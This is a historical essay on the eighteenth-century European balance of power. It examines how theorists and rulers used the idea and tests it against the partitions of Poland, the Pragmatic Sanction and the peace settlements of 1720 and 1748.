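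Vattel accepted the first half of Justi's argument in the same year, when he wrote that growth alone gives no right to attack. Justi's challenge about motives is too demanding. A state that joins a coalition because it fears being the next victim has an interest in the outcome, and Vattel expected such common interests to hold confederacies together. Justi's argument was also convenient for Prussia, which had grown strong partly through its administration and was fighting a coalition that wanted to break it up. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Justi was no more detached than the governments he accused of hiding their interests.

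Immanuel Kant dismissed the balance in a 1793 essay on theory and practice. He called the hope of a permanent universal peace through a European balance "a pure illusion", in the translation that Sofka quotes with approval. Kant compared it to a house in a story by Jonathan Swift, whose builder balanced it so perfectly that it collapsed when a sparrow landed on the roof. He wanted states to submit instead to public laws backed by force.

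This objection is strong against the Utrecht treaties, which promised peace. It is weaker against Hume and Vattel, who hoped the balance would preserve the liberty of states and expected states to fight for it.

### Poland: the balance at work or betrayed

The three powers that carried out the first partition of Poland in 1772 appealed to the balance, as did their critics, so both sides had to say what they meant by it. In the preamble to the partition treaty, as Schvéd summarises it, the powers blamed a "spirit of discord" for the anarchy in Poland. They said that the country might disintegrate and that its condition endangered the peace of its neighbours, and with it the European balance. They thus justified taking a third of Poland as a way to protect the balance.

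An unsigned article in the *Annual Register*, a British yearbook of politics and literature, took the opposite view. The writer called the partition of Poland "the first very great breach in the modern political system of Europe". He objected that three rulers had dismembered a kingdom without even pretending to be at war with it or to have a right to it. He also argued that Poland had stood between Russia and the German powers, and that weakening it had greatly increased Russian influence.

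The writer was probably Edmund Burke. *Edmund Burke, Poland, and the Commonwealth of Europe* (2020) notes that the passage has been widely attributed to him since the early nineteenth century, and that he probably wrote much of the yearbook's historical section in the 1770s. Burke took a similar view in a private letter of January 1774, which is certainly his. He called Poland only a breakfast for the three powers, said there were not many Polands to be found, and wondered where they would dine, since they would run out of weak neighbours as the invented states A, B and C did.

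Burke had not always admired the balance. He made his complaint about its fruitless wars in 1760, during a very destructive one. According to the 2020 article, the Polish crisis crystallised his view that the balance guaranteed peace on the continent and gave European society a distinctive spirit. He therefore saw the partition as an attack on the system by members who had stopped observing it.

Gentz also considered the partition a betrayal. Kronenbitter reports that Gentz used it as an example of the "abuse of the form", one of the failings he blamed for Napoleon's domination of Europe. This description supports the revisionist view more than Burke's does, because it implies that the three powers could use the ordinary methods of balance politics to destroy a state as well as to protect one.

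The definitions explain part of the disagreement. Campbell and Burns print Vattel's and Gentz's close together as if they were much the same, but they lead to different conclusions about the partition of 1772. The balance survived by Vattel's definition, because no single potentate could prescribe laws to Europe afterwards, though Vattel would have had no lawful ground for defending the seizure. It did not survive by Gentz's, because three states damaged Poland's essential rights and nobody effectively resisted. Schroeder could reply that Burke and Gentz were describing a balance they wished for, while Frederick and Catherine practised the one that existed. Gentz in particular had a reason to present the balance as a sound principle that bad rulers had abused, since he wanted the powers to revive it against Napoleon. After Napoleon's defeat, however, he wrote to the governor of Wallachia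 that the principle of counterweights had too often troubled Europe and covered it in blood.

### What rulers said, and to whom

In a memorandum on the partition of Poland, George III of Britain called the agreement of the three courts "subversive of every idea of their mutual jealousies, and of the balance of Europe", and wanted Britain, France and the Dutch to combine against them. He probably meant it, since this was a working paper and not a speech. But his government did nothing, and his speech to Parliament in November 1772 did not mention Poland. Schvéd attributes this to the risk that serious action against Prussia and Austria would have posed to Hanover, the king's German territory.

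Frederick II was blunter in private. In his political testament of 1752 he compared Poland to an artichoke, to be eaten leaf by leaf. In a later memoir, which Fordham University publishes in an English extract, he explained that the gains of 1772 mattered because they joined Pomerania to East Prussia and gave him control of the Vistula, so he could defend East Prussia and collect tolls on Polish trade. He does not mention the balance in that passage. Maria Theresa wrote in a letter that the "unfortunate partition" was costing her ten years of her life. Her regret may have been real, but she signed and did not reduce Austria's share. Schvéd adds that one of her earlier worries was that Austria could not gain as much as its rivals.

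Sofka ends his account of Catherine II's conquests with her remark of 1794, "Who gains nothing, loses", which he treats as revealing her aims. It is weak evidence, because he takes it from a textbook by Derek McKay and H. M. Scott and does not say whom she was addressing or on what occasion. By 1794 Russia had also partitioned Poland twice and was about to do so again, so the remark gives little indication of what Catherine wanted in 1772. It could express a simple desire for land, or the fear of falling behind that Schroeder traces to the custom of compensation.

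Other striking lines are inventions. In 1773 John Lind, an English barrister who had worked for the Polish king, probably wrote satirical dialogues about the partition. In them, King Frederick of Prussia admits that the partition is unjust by "the old notions" and cures his twinges of conscience with doses of modern philosophy. The speech is good evidence of what British readers could believe about Frederick, but not of his actual views.

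### Motive, limit or cover

A minister who invoked the balance may have been sincere. He may also have known that his allies or Parliament would accept no other reason, so that the need to justify himself limited what he could do. Or he may have wanted a province and needed a respectable explanation. Hume had already noticed the difficulty of judging motives when he discussed the Greek cities that kept changing sides. He wrote that the effects were the same whether the cities acted from jealousy or prudence, and he didn't believe the Athenians' claim to have rescued Sparta out of generosity.

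In *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, Andersen (2016) asks what people achieved with the phrase rather than what it stood for. He follows its use from seventeenth-century England to the University of Göttingen, in George III's Hanover, and eventually to American political science. He found that it became public enough for political controversy only in the mid-seventeenth century, although it is usually said to have ancient roots. Hume could still be right that the Greeks acted on the idea, but nobody in Athens had to defend a policy in these terms.

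By the eighteenth century, British ministers had to justify their foreign policy to others. One dispute that Andersen studies is the Ochakov controversy of 1791, when William Pitt the Younger prepared to make Russia return a captured Ottoman fortress on the Black Sea. The government argued that the European balance was at stake. The opposition asked why such a distant place should matter to Britain, and Pitt lost support and gave up the plan. Whatever he privately believed, he could not go ahead without an argument that others accepted. The need for justification limited policy here, but it did so by stopping an attempt to check an expanding power, and Russia kept the fortress.

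Jeremy Black's work on British politics and the press shows that much of the public language about the balance served domestic quarrels. In a passage quoted by Sofka, Black explains that people commonly believed each state had one natural policy and blamed any departure from it on corrupt or incompetent ministers. Critics could therefore attack a government by appealing to the balance. Some people distrusted these appeals. A British author complained in 1744 that the balance was the "pretence" for war with France, and that Parliament had never explained what it was, although it had cost the nation over 300 million. Pamphlets like these are better evidence of what the public would tolerate than of why a cabinet chose war.

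To tell whether the balance of power was a real motive, historians need papers that ministers wrote before a decision, for readers they had no need to impress, and preferably a case in which the balance conflicted with their own gain. A pretext is easier to recognise when an insider admits it, as Gentz, the secretary of the Congress of Vienna, did in February 1815. He wrote that fine phrases about a lasting peace and a just distribution of strength were meant to calm the peoples and lend the meeting dignity, while its real purpose was to divide the spoils. No equally frank admission accompanies the treaty of 1772, but the contrast between its preamble and Frederick's remarks about tolls suggests a similar pretext.

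Yet Frederick also used balance arguments in private. When he met the emperor Joseph II in 1770, he said that Polish anarchy threatened the balance among the great powers, and that only a lawful agreement could stop one of them from taking too much. He was trying to persuade a rival, so this proves little about what he believed. His political testament of 1768 is stronger evidence, because he wrote it for his successors. Sofka himself describes it as littered with balance-of-power language, and according to Schvéd, Frederick also said in it that he wanted Polish Royal Prussia and the bishopric of Ermland. The testament fits Schroeder's reading better than Sofka's, since a ruler could believe in the balance and still want his neighbour's land. But we cannot tell from the text whether Frederick wanted those provinces because of the balance, or understood the balance in a way that happened to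 require them.

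## Partition and compensation in practice

Frederick II had wanted Polish Royal Prussia, the province that separated East Prussia from the rest of his lands, for at least twenty years when he acquired it in 1772. He succeeded because Russia and Austria had found their own reasons to take land from Poland. The negotiations among the three governments are a better guide to how the balance worked than their ministers' praise of it, because each government had to decide how much to let its rivals take and what it wanted in return.

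### Keeping Poland weak

Poland was too weak to resist. Under the liberum veto, any deputy in the Sejm, the Polish parliament, could break up a session and void its decisions. In 1717, after Russian mediation between the king and the nobles, the Sejm limited the standing army to 24,000 men, and the treasury had money for only about half of them. Prussia, with a much smaller population, had an army of about 80,000 by 1740.

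Kordel (2017), in *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Eighteen-Century Alliance Treaties of the Neighbouring Countries, 1720–72*, uses the neighbours' treaties with one another to show that they worked to keep Poland weak. In 1719 the emperor Charles VI and the rulers of Hanover and Saxony formed an alliance to push Russian troops out of Poland and guarantee its territory. The clauses on Poland needed the Sejm's approval, and Russian and Prussian diplomats helped to end the session before it approved anything. In February 1720 Russia and Prussia promised each other to keep Poland out of the alliance and to protect the "liberties" of its nobles, by which they meant the veto, the elective throne and the small army. They repeated the promise in successive treaties until 1772, and Russia got Sweden and Austria to accept it too.

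Prussia wanted land from a weak Poland, while Russia wanted to control the whole country and saw no reason to share it. Zielińska (2010), in *The Polish Commonwealth of the Day of Stanislas Augustus*, notes that Prussia was already raising the idea of partition in 1709–11 and that Peter the Great called it impracticable.

In 1764 the Czartoryski family, who led the Polish reformers, tried to abolish the veto shortly before their relative Stanislas Augustus was elected king. Russia, which had sent troops to support his election, threatened to use them against the Czartoryskis. Zielińska complains that some leading western historians present Catherine II as open to reform and Frederick as the obstacle. They relied on the Prussian envoy's reports, which are in French, and overlooked Catherine's instructions in Russian, which forbade even the smallest interference with the veto. In a 1768 treaty,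 Russia made the Sejm accept Russia as guarantor of the Polish constitution and promised to protect Poland's territory.

The custom of compensation explains very little of what happened in Poland over these fifty years, because no state was matching another's gains there. Russia, the strongest state in the region, dominated its weak neighbour, and Prussia helped in the hope of a reward. Checking Russia would have meant supporting the Polish reformers against it, and neither Prussia nor Austria tried that. These decades fit Sofka's picture of states pursuing primacy better than they fit Schroeder's rules.

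### How a Turkish war became a partition

Russia's control over Poland broke down soon after the treaty of 1768. Nobles who objected to Russian interference and to equal rights for non-Catholics formed the Confederation of Bar and took up arms. The Ottoman Empire declared war on Russia that October. Russia began to win in 1769, and by the middle of 1771 its armies had overrun the Crimea and crossed the Danube.

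These victories alarmed the Austrians, who hoped to take much of the Balkans themselves. In July 1771 Austria made an alliance with the Ottomans, promising to help them recover their lost lands in return for money and some territory. According to Kordel, Austria collected the first instalment but never ratified the treaty, and it was soon negotiating in secret for a share of Poland. In 1775 it took the province of Bukovina from the Ottomans.

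Frederick was allied with Russia and was paying it subsidies for the Turkish war. If Austria and Russia fought, he would probably have to fight as well, less than ten years after a war that had nearly destroyed his kingdom. One way to avoid this was for Russia to give up some of its Balkan conquests and take land in Poland instead, with Prussia and Austria also taking Polish land to match Russia's gains. The Austrian chancellor Kaunitz had suggested something similar in 1769, with Prussia taking Royal Prussia and Courland, a Baltic duchy under the Polish crown, and returning Silesia to Austria.

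Austria was the first to occupy Polish land. It took the Spiš district on the Hungarian border in February 1769 and several neighbouring districts in the summer of 1770. Frederick reported this to Count Solms, his envoy in St Petersburg, in a letter of 20 February 1771, which is included in German History in Documents and Images' *Correspondence Preceding the First Partition of Poland (1770-71)*. He wrote that the Austrians had put a cordon around as many as ninety-seven villages and were probably preparing a legal case for keeping them.

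Frederick argued that the question was "no longer one of maintaining Poland intact", because the Austrians already meant to cut it up. The aim now was to keep the dismemberment from upsetting the balance between Austria and Prussia. He saw no way to do this except to occupy a small province, as the Austrians had done, on the strength of "old claims which the archives will produce for me". He thought that only the Poles had a right to complain, and that they had forfeited any claim to consideration.

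This is almost purely an argument for compensation. Frederick even offered to give the province back if Austria withdrew. But a week later he wrote to Solms that Austria would never leave unless someone forced it out, and he no longer mentioned giving anything back. He now also wanted a piece of Poland in return for his subsidies and wartime losses. He eventually received far more than the equivalent of ninety-seven villages.

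The second letter does not fit well with the usual explanation, which Sofka repeats, that Frederick proposed a partition to distract Catherine from the Balkans. Frederick told Solms that it should not matter to Russia where it found its compensation and that it need not look only to Poland, but that he himself could not do without a Polish province. His brother Prince Henry had been urging him to expand along the Baltic since at least June 1770. Frederick replied that such plans were worth keeping in reserve. He thought Prussia too weak to hold the balance between Austria and Russia without risk, and complained that neither was eager to help it grow.

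Dukwicz (2011) argues in *The Internal Situation in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth (1769–1771)* that Frederick's part matters less than historians have supposed, because Catherine made the decision between April and November 1770. On her account, Catherine was punishing Poland for trying to become more independent. Stanislas Augustus and the Czartoryskis refused to help Russia against the Bar rebels unless Russia gave up part of its guarantee of the constitution, and the Russian ambassador could not find other Poles to govern through. In June 1770 Catherine's government ordered the army to ravage its opponents' estates, chiefly those of the Czartoryskis and their supporters, but they did not give way. That October Russia told Prussia that it was ready to drop its promise to protect Polish territory.

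Dukwicz admits that she has no direct proof of a decision in 1770. She infers it from a change in what St Petersburg wrote to its ambassador in Warsaw. From that November, his main task was to suppress the rebellion and no longer to build a pro-Russian party. Frederick's letter gives her some support. He recalled that news of the Austrian occupation had made many people at the Russian court think of equal gains for all Poland's neighbours, but he added that the idea had not won general support. This suggests that he, at least, did not know of a settled decision. By March 1771, Solms and Nikita Panin, Catherine's foreign minister, were discussing which lands Prussia would get.

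If Dukwicz is right that the partition began with Russia losing control of a country it dominated, the balance of power does not explain why Catherine wanted to dismember Poland, though it does help to explain why she shared it. One party at the Russian court had favoured annexing Polish land for Russia alone since at least 1763, when General Zakhar Chernyshev proposed taking the same territory that Russia took in 1772. Kordel thinks Catherine gave up this idea because she did not want to risk a hostile move by Prussia during the Turkish war.

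### The three shares

Russia and Prussia signed a secret convention on 17 February 1772 and backdated it by a month so that nobody would think Austria's attitude had influenced them. They agreed to present the annexations as the recovery of old rights, or as an indemnity where they could find no legal title. They also planned joint action in case Austria opposed them, but Austria had already decided to take part. Two days later Maria Theresa signed a declaration that recognised their claims, on condition that the three powers made equal gains.

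Bargaining over what counted as equal continued in St Petersburg until the final treaties of 5 August. Kordel gives the following figures for the shares, including later frontier adjustments. The percentages and densities are calculated from these figures.

| | Area (sq. km) | Share of area | Population | Share of population | People per sq. km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 92,000 | 44% | 1,300,000 | 29% | 14 |
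| Austria | 83,000 | 39% | 2,650,000 | 58% | 32 |
| Prussia | 36,000 | 17% | 580,000 | 13% | 16 |

The shares taken in the First Partition of Poland in 1772 were equal only if the powers measured them by something other than land or population. Austria received more than four times as many new subjects as Prussia, as well as valuable salt mines. Russia received the largest area, with a frontier along the Dvina and Dnieper rivers, but much of it was thinly populated. Prussia received the least land and the fewest people, and Catherine would not let Frederick have the port of Danzig. But the land link to East Prussia and the tolls on the Vistula made his share more valuable to him than one would expect from its population.

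The gains look more even in proportion to each power's existing population. Prussia had perhaps four million people before the partition and the Habsburg lands perhaps 17 million, and each grew by roughly 15 per cent. Russia, with well over 20 million, grew by only about 5 per cent. This gives some support to Teschke's claim that rulers considered a settlement balanced when they all gained in proportion. But nothing suggests that the negotiators made this calculation, and Russia, the strongest of the three, had by far the smallest relative gain.

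Bargaining power explains the shares better than equality does. Russia was still at war with the Ottomans and could not risk another enemy. Catherine had at first considered leaving Austria out, but Austria could have challenged the whole settlement if it received no share, so Russia and Prussia had to satisfy it. Prussia could gain nothing in Poland without Russian consent. Nobody had defined "equality" in these talks, so the Austrians could invoke it while asking for most of the people.

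The principle still made some difference. All three powers accepted that none of them should gain while the others got nothing, so Austria could demand a share even though it had done little to bring about the partition. If governments had cared only about what they could seize, Russia would have had less reason to admit a third partner. Custom seems to have determined who was entitled to a share, but the powers bargained over its size.

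The Sejm ratified Poland's losses on 30 September 1773, while foreign troops were in the country. *The Partitions of Poland, 1772-1795*, from German History in Documents and Images, puts the losses at about a third of Poland's people and almost a third of its land.

### Why nobody stopped it

France was the obvious candidate to oppose the partition. It had supported the Bar rebels, had fought over the Polish succession in the 1730s, and counted Poland, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire among its traditional friends, but it was also Austria's ally. According to the dispatch summarised in The National Archives' *Folio 146*, the foreign minister, d'Aiguillon, told the Austrian ambassador in March 1772 that France had to help the emperor only if someone attacked him in his own dominions, and that its treaty commitment on Poland covered only the free election of a king.

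In December the French ambassador in London admitted he was ashamed of his country's feeble role, but reproached the British for permitting the partition. According to The National Archives' *Folio 220*, Lord Rochford, the secretary of state who dealt with France, answered that Britain could do little and that the matter affected France more closely. This was a clear case of buck-passing, since each government thought the other should have acted.

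D'Aiguillon proposed an alliance in 1773, after the three powers had occupied their shares of Poland. The French ambassador asked Britain to join France in opposing the partition, the growth of Prussia and a possible Russian attack on Sweden. Rochford reported his reply in a dispatch of 16 March, which is summarised in The National Archives' *Folio 102*. He said that France could have reacted earlier and should now stop encouraging the Ottomans to prolong their war with Russia. He compared the French proposal to mustard after dinner and said it was too late to do much more.

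Some contemporaries thought that France and Britain could have made a difference by acting together. The Bavarian minister Seinsheim wrote in September 1772 that friendship between the Bourbon powers and Britain was the only way to preserve the equilibrium. Black (1991), in *Anglo-French Relations 1763-1775*, doubts that an agreement would have achieved much or lasted long. France and Britain distrusted each other, were short of money, and faced no pressing common danger in western Europe. George III and most of his ministers wanted to avoid continental commitments. They judged the threat from France by the size of its navy and its designs on the Low Countries, and worried little about the rise of Russia. Britain had even helped a Russian squadron reach the Mediterranean in 1769–70 to fight the Ottomans.

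In the spring of 1773 Britain armed against France. The French had begun fitting out a fleet at Toulon, and the British feared that it would sail against the Russians in the Mediterranean. On 27 April the British ambassador in Paris, Lord Stormont, wrote that he believed Britain's firmness had deterred the French, according to The National Archives' *Folio 77*. Britain had good reason to watch the French navy, its most dangerous rival at sea, but arming against France did nothing to check the states that were actually expanding.

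Balance theory can account for the lack of resistance to the partition of Poland in 1772. It predicts resistance to a state that threatens to dominate the others, and neither Russia, Prussia nor Austria dominated Europe. Together, though, the three could do almost anything they liked in the east. One British official feared that they were now masters of the continent and could partition it as they wished. A coalition against them would have had to include at least one of the three, and all three had just received Polish land.

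### The partitions of 1793 and 1795

What was left of Poland was still larger than most European states. After 1787 it had another chance to recover, because Russia was again at war with the Ottomans, and soon with Sweden too. In 1790 Poland made an alliance with Prussia, which was then on bad terms with Russia and Austria. On 3 May 1791 the Sejm adopted a constitution that abolished the liberum veto and made the throne hereditary.

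Catherine made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792 and invaded Poland in May. Prussia refused to help Poland, its ally, arguing that it had never promised to defend the new constitution. It then asked for Polish land as compensation for the cost of fighting revolutionary France. In 1793 Russia took roughly 250,000 square kilometres and three million people. Prussia took a little under 60,000 square kilometres, including Danzig, with about a million people. Austria received no Polish land. Its partners promised to support exchanging the distant Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria, but the exchange never happened.

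These bargains depended much less on equality than those of 1772. Russia took more than four times as much land as Prussia, in response to a reform that threatened no one's territory. Prussia asked for compensation from Poland, its own ally, for a war against another country, although Poland had gained nothing. Compensation had previously meant restoring a balance that a rival's gain had upset, but Prussia now used it to recover its expenses from the country least able to refuse.

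In 1794 Tadeusz Kościuszko led a rising against the partition, and Russian and Prussian troops defeated it. Austria, which had gained nothing from that partition, now insisted on a share as compensation. Austria and Prussia quarrelled over Kraków, and the three powers did not complete their agreement until October 1795. Russia took about 120,000 square kilometres, and Austria and Prussia took about 50,000 each, which left no Polish state.

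In the invented example, compensation stopped working once state D had nothing left to give. Burke wondered in 1774 whose territory the partitioning powers would take after Poland's. In 1797 Austria, one of those powers, accepted most of the neutral Venetian Republic from France in return for giving up the Austrian Netherlands and Lombardy.

### What Charles VI paid for the Pragmatic Sanction

Governments also used compensation to obtain promises. Charles VI had no surviving son, and he decreed in the Pragmatic Sanction of 1713 that his lands should pass undivided to a daughter if necessary. From the 1720s he gave foreign powers compensation in return for recognising his daughter Maria Theresa's right to inherit.

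| | What Charles offered | What the power did after he died in 1740 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1726: recognition of its leading role in Poland | Gave no help against Prussia |
| Prussia | 1728: support for its claim to the duchy of Berg on the Rhine | Invaded Silesia |
| Britain | 1731: closure of the Ostend Company, which traded with Asia from the Austrian Netherlands | Paid subsidies and later sent troops, but urged her to give up Silesia |
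| Saxony | 1733: support for its ruler's election as king of Poland | Joined the attack in 1741 |
| France | 1738: Lorraine, after the death of an interim duke | Sent an army to support a rival claimant |

France's terms led to a series of territorial exchanges. Stanislas Leszczyński, the father-in-law of Louis XV, had lost the contest for the Polish throne and received Lorraine for life as compensation. Its duke, Francis, who married Maria Theresa, had to give it up and received Tuscany instead. When Stanislas died in 1766, Lorraine passed to France. Black considers it effectively French from the moment Stanislas became duke, so Charles had given France Lorraine almost at once in return for a promise it would not have to keep until he died.

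The concessions gave the other powers little reason to keep their promises. France and Britain already had what they wanted, and the agreements did not require them to give it back if they broke their word. Prussia had a grievance because Charles had joined the other powers in opposing its claim to Berg in 1738, although Frederick would have wanted Silesia anyway. The French argued that their guarantee could not override the older rights of others, such as the elector of Bavaria, who had never accepted the Pragmatic Sanction and claimed the Habsburg inheritance himself. Zielińska notes that Russia refused to support Austria against Prussia from 1740, although their alliance plainly required it. In 1743 Russia recognised Frederick's possession of Silesia.

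Frederick's invasion was not compensation in the sense he later used in his letter to Solms, because Austria had gained nothing in 1740 that he needed to match. He had a full treasury and a large army, while Austria had an inexperienced ruler and a disputed inheritance. This supports Sofka, who cites the collapse of the Pragmatic Sanction as evidence that eighteenth-century agreements were worth little. Schroeder's rules apply better to what came next, when Bavaria, Saxony and France made their own claims now that Prussia had taken something.

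### Other partition schemes

Poland was the only large state that partition destroyed, but governments planned many others:

- Austria and Spain discussed annexing parts of France in 1725.
- Bavaria and Saxony agreed in 1741, with French support, to divide Bohemia, Moravia and other Habsburg lands between them.
- Austria and France planned in 1757 to reduce Prussia to a minor state and give parts of it to Austria, Saxony and Sweden.
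- Russia and Prussia considered dividing Sweden on several occasions.
- Catherine II and Joseph II corresponded in 1782 about dividing the Ottoman lands in the Balkans.
- The Prussian minister Hertzberg proposed in 1789 that Austria should return its share of Poland and take Ottoman territory instead, after which the Poles would give Danzig to Prussia.

Some of these schemes were signed agreements and others little more than talk, so their number is a poor measure of danger. But the list supports Schroeder's remark that such plans were a normal part of politics. Hertzberg's plan illustrates how ministers thought. He meant to give Poland a province back, but only as one step in a series of exchanges that would end with a gain for Prussia.

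### Whether partition preserved the system

The events of 1772 lend considerable support to the traditional account. Three great powers with conflicting ambitions avoided a general war, none gained much more than the others, and Russia had to share territory it would have preferred to keep for itself. Sofka cites the historian Herbert Kaplan, who thought the partition partly a failure for Catherine because she had wanted all of Poland as well as large gains in the Balkans. She would probably have gained more if her neighbours had been weaker.

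The German historian Klaus Zernack called the Russo-Prussian policy of keeping Poland weak "negative Polish policy" and held that the partition preserved the European system. One argument for this view is that the three partitioning powers now shared an interest in keeping what they had taken. Kordel agrees that they were inclined to work closely together for that purpose, despite differing interests elsewhere.

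But the common interest was not very strong. Austria and Prussia went to war over Bavaria only six years after sharing out Polish land, and nearly did so again in 1790, when Prussia was allied with the Poles. It is hard to know how near a general war was in 1772. Russia and Prussia took the danger seriously enough to plan for Austrian resistance. Yet Kordel describes an Austrian government that did its best to avoid fighting Russia, and if he is right, the partition may have prevented a war that Austria did not intend to start. Zernack's argument also depends on treating the strongest states as the whole system. Anyone who thinks, as Gentz did, that the system was partly meant to protect the independence of weaker states has to regard the partition as a failure.

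Poland was an intermediary state, a smaller state that separated the great powers around it and gave each some influence. It served this purpose badly after 1717, because Russian armies crossed it at will and Russian ambassadors often told its kings what to do. Even so, it kept Russia, Prussia and Austria apart along most of their frontiers. After the final partition in 1795, the three bordered one another directly, so any quarrel over a border district was between great powers.

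The later partitions also damaged the great powers' efforts against France. Prussia kept troops in Poland that it could have sent to the Rhine, and its quarrel with Austria over Polish land was one reason it made a separate peace with France in April 1795. France was by then the only state with a realistic prospect of dominating the continent, so Prussia was not following a balancing policy when it put Poland ahead of the war.

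Defenders of the partitioning powers also argued that the Poles had brought the partitions on themselves. The historian Jerzy Lukowski notes that many observers thought so at the time. Some Polish historians later agreed, most famously Michał Bobrzyński in 1879, who blamed the lack of a strong government. Seliška, in *Žečpospoļitas dalīšanas (1772–1795)*, traces how these judgements changed with historians' politics and the events of their own day.

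Poland's weakness was partly domestic in origin. The liberum veto was a Polish institution, and many nobles valued it as protection against royal tyranny. The Bar rebels fought Russian control, but they also defended the old liberties that made it easy. A stronger Polish state might have deterred its neighbours, or at least been harder to attack.

Poland's neighbours had promised one another since 1720 to prevent reforms that would have made it stronger, and Russia enforced that promise in 1764. In the preamble to their convention of February 1772, Russia and Prussia cited Polish anarchy as a reason for taking Polish land, although they had protected its causes for half a century. The Poles finally abolished the liberum veto in May 1791, and Russia invaded just over a year later. Sweden's monarchy was similarly weak, and Russia wanted to keep it that way, but Gustav III seized power in a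 coup in August 1772. Sweden kept its territory, but most of it lay across the sea from Russia, whose armies were busy elsewhere. The Polish constitution made partition easier, but the treaties and the invasion of 1792 are strong evidence against the idea that better laws alone would have saved the country.

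## Why wars and ambitions stopped short

Eighteenth-century governments did not always take what they could. Some gave back conquests at a peace conference, settled for a small part of what they had claimed, or called off a war that had barely begun. These cases are the strongest evidence for the traditional account, because the balance seems to have held ambitious rulers back. But the rulers may instead have stopped because they could not afford more fighting.

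The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the balance of power restrained governments, they should have stopped when other states combined against them or were about to, even if they still had money and troops. If limited resources restrained them, they should have stopped when money and troops ran out, whoever was opposing them, then kept their aims and tried again once they recovered.

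### The Anglo-French alliance, 1716–31

The treaties of 1713–14 did not make peace between Spain and Austria. The emperor Charles VI refused to recognise Philip V as king of Spain, and Philip wanted to recover the Italian lands that Spain had lost. Neither wanted to compromise. Storrs (2022), in *The War of the Quadruple Alliance (1718-20)*, reports that Charles's minister Pentenriedter asked for Mexico and Peru when he saw an early peace plan in 1716.

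Britain and France designed the plan. George I feared that France would help the Jacobites, who wanted to put the exiled Stuarts back on the British throne. The duke of Orleans, regent for the young Louis XV, feared that Philip would claim the French crown if the boy died. In November 1716 they agreed to support each other, and they proposed terms for Charles and Philip. Charles would give up his claim to Spain, and Philip's son Don Carlos would inherit Parma and Tuscany when their ruling families died out. Victor Amadeus, the duke of Savoy, would have to give Sicily to Charles and take Sardinia instead.

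Philip chose to fight, sending 9,000 men to seize Sardinia in 1717 and more than 30,000 to Sicily in 1718. In August 1718 Britain, France and Charles formed the Quadruple Alliance to impose the plan, though the Dutch, the expected fourth member, never joined. That month a British fleet defeated the Spanish fleet off Cape Passaro in Sicily.

Philip's chief minister, Alberoni, had already admitted in a private letter that Spain could drive the Austrians out of Italy only if it found allies. He tried hard to find some. A plot to overthrow Orleans failed and brought France into the war. Charles XII of Sweden, whom Alberoni hoped to turn against Britain, died at a siege in Norway. A storm stopped the main Spanish expedition to Britain, and the roughly 300 men who reached Scotland were soon defeated. French troops invaded northern Spain in 1719. Philip dismissed Alberoni that December and accepted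 the alliance's terms in February 1720.

Philip still had troops. Later in 1720 he was preparing an expedition to Ceuta in North Africa, which the British envoy, William Stanhope, reported at one point would involve 35,000 men, more than had invaded Sicily. Money was short in Madrid, but a government that could plan an operation of this size was not exhausted. But it had failed to find a single major ally against three powers, as the balance explanation predicts.

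Cost did more to restrain the powers that opposed him. James Stanhope, the British minister behind the plan, admitted in 1716 that his country needed peace to restore its finances, and the Dutch stayed neutral largely because the previous war had cost them so much. British ministers also feared that a wider war would help the Jacobites. They let Charles use their fleet to move troops to Sicily and Sardinia, but not to take his quarrel with Philip any further.

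Britain and France deliberately cooperated to uphold most of the Utrecht settlement. James Stanhope thought the peace of 1713 worth preserving, although his fellow Whigs had attacked it as a Tory betrayal of Britain's allies. In August 1718 he offered Spain Gibraltar if it would accept the Anglo-French plan. Being willing to give up a gain is good evidence of a balancing policy, but Alberoni refused the offer, so Britain never had to carry it out. According to Black (1985), in *The Anglo-French Alliance 1716-1731*, George I promised in 1721 to ask Parliament to return Gibraltar, then evaded the promise.

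Under the settlement, Victor Amadeus gave up Sicily, which he had wanted to keep. The grand duke of Tuscany resented the greater powers' assumption that they could decide his succession. Even Charles's ministers objected to a draft preamble in which the mediators seemed to hand out states without regard to dynastic right. Weaker rulers had little influence in 1720, as in the partition of 1772, but Victor Amadeus at least received another kingdom, and Britain and France took no land for themselves.

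The Anglo-French alliance worked best when both partners felt threatened. In the early 1720s they quarrelled over Russia, which George I saw as a danger to Hanover and France hoped to win as a friend. Austria and Spain allied in 1725, and Russia and Prussia joined their side the next year. Britain and France drew together again and planned to send a French army across the Rhine if anyone attacked Hanover. When Prussia threatened Hanover in 1729, the French representative in Berlin declared that France would support George II. Prussia did not attack, and George credited his allies. He was not a neutral witness, so Prussian papers would be better evidence of why Prussia held back.

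Black argues that after James Stanhope died in 1721, neither the British nor the French government regarded their alliance as much more than an expedient. In 1729 British ministers congratulated themselves that they had done nothing to make French friendship "absolutely necessary". Britain came to terms with Austria in March 1731, without France. That summer Britain and France each feared an attack by the other, but they did not formally go to war until 1744.

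Sofka argues that both governments were too insecure at home to risk a war. This explains well why they wanted an alliance, but not the effect it had on Spain, or perhaps on Prussia. Dull writes in *The French Navy and the Seven Years' War* that the continent had no major war for twelve years from the middle of 1721, its longest peace of the century. Austria, Russia and Prussia had large armies, he argues, but could not afford a major war without help, so Britain and France, with their richer economies, could act as joint arbiters of Europe. If Dull is right, the three powers' lack of money mattered partly because the two states that could have paid them were working together.

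### The peace of Aix-la-Chapelle, 1748

France entered the War of the Austrian Succession to break up the Habsburg lands. Louis XV ignored the advice of his chief minister, Fleury, and sent armies that captured Prague in November 1741 and almost took Vienna. Frederick II wanted to keep Silesia, Philip V wanted an Italian principality for a younger son, and Maria Theresa wanted to keep her inheritance whole.

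Maria Theresa found allies in Britain, the Dutch Republic and eventually Sardinia, and by the end of 1743 the French were back across the Rhine. This is better evidence for the balance of power than the peace treaty, because France had tried to disable another great power permanently and states it had not attacked helped to prevent it.

The French then did much better in the Austrian Netherlands, where they repeatedly defeated the allied armies. They captured the Dutch border fortresses and entered Dutch territory, yet in 1748 they agreed to give back everything they had taken there. They also returned Madras in India in exchange for Louisbourg, a fortress on the approaches to Canada. Prussia kept Silesia, and Philip's son received Parma from Austria.

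France was under both financial and military pressure to make peace. Dull puts the cost of the war to France at almost a billion livres, or nearly four years of royal income. The British navy was severely disrupting French trade, and the French finance minister had repeatedly warned the king that the financial system might collapse. Meanwhile 30,000 Russian soldiers, hired by the British and Dutch, were on their way to the Netherlands. France's opponents were short of money too. Britain and France had held peace talks on and off since 1746, and when the Dutch withdrew from the arrangement to hire the Russians, Britain agreed preliminary terms with France.

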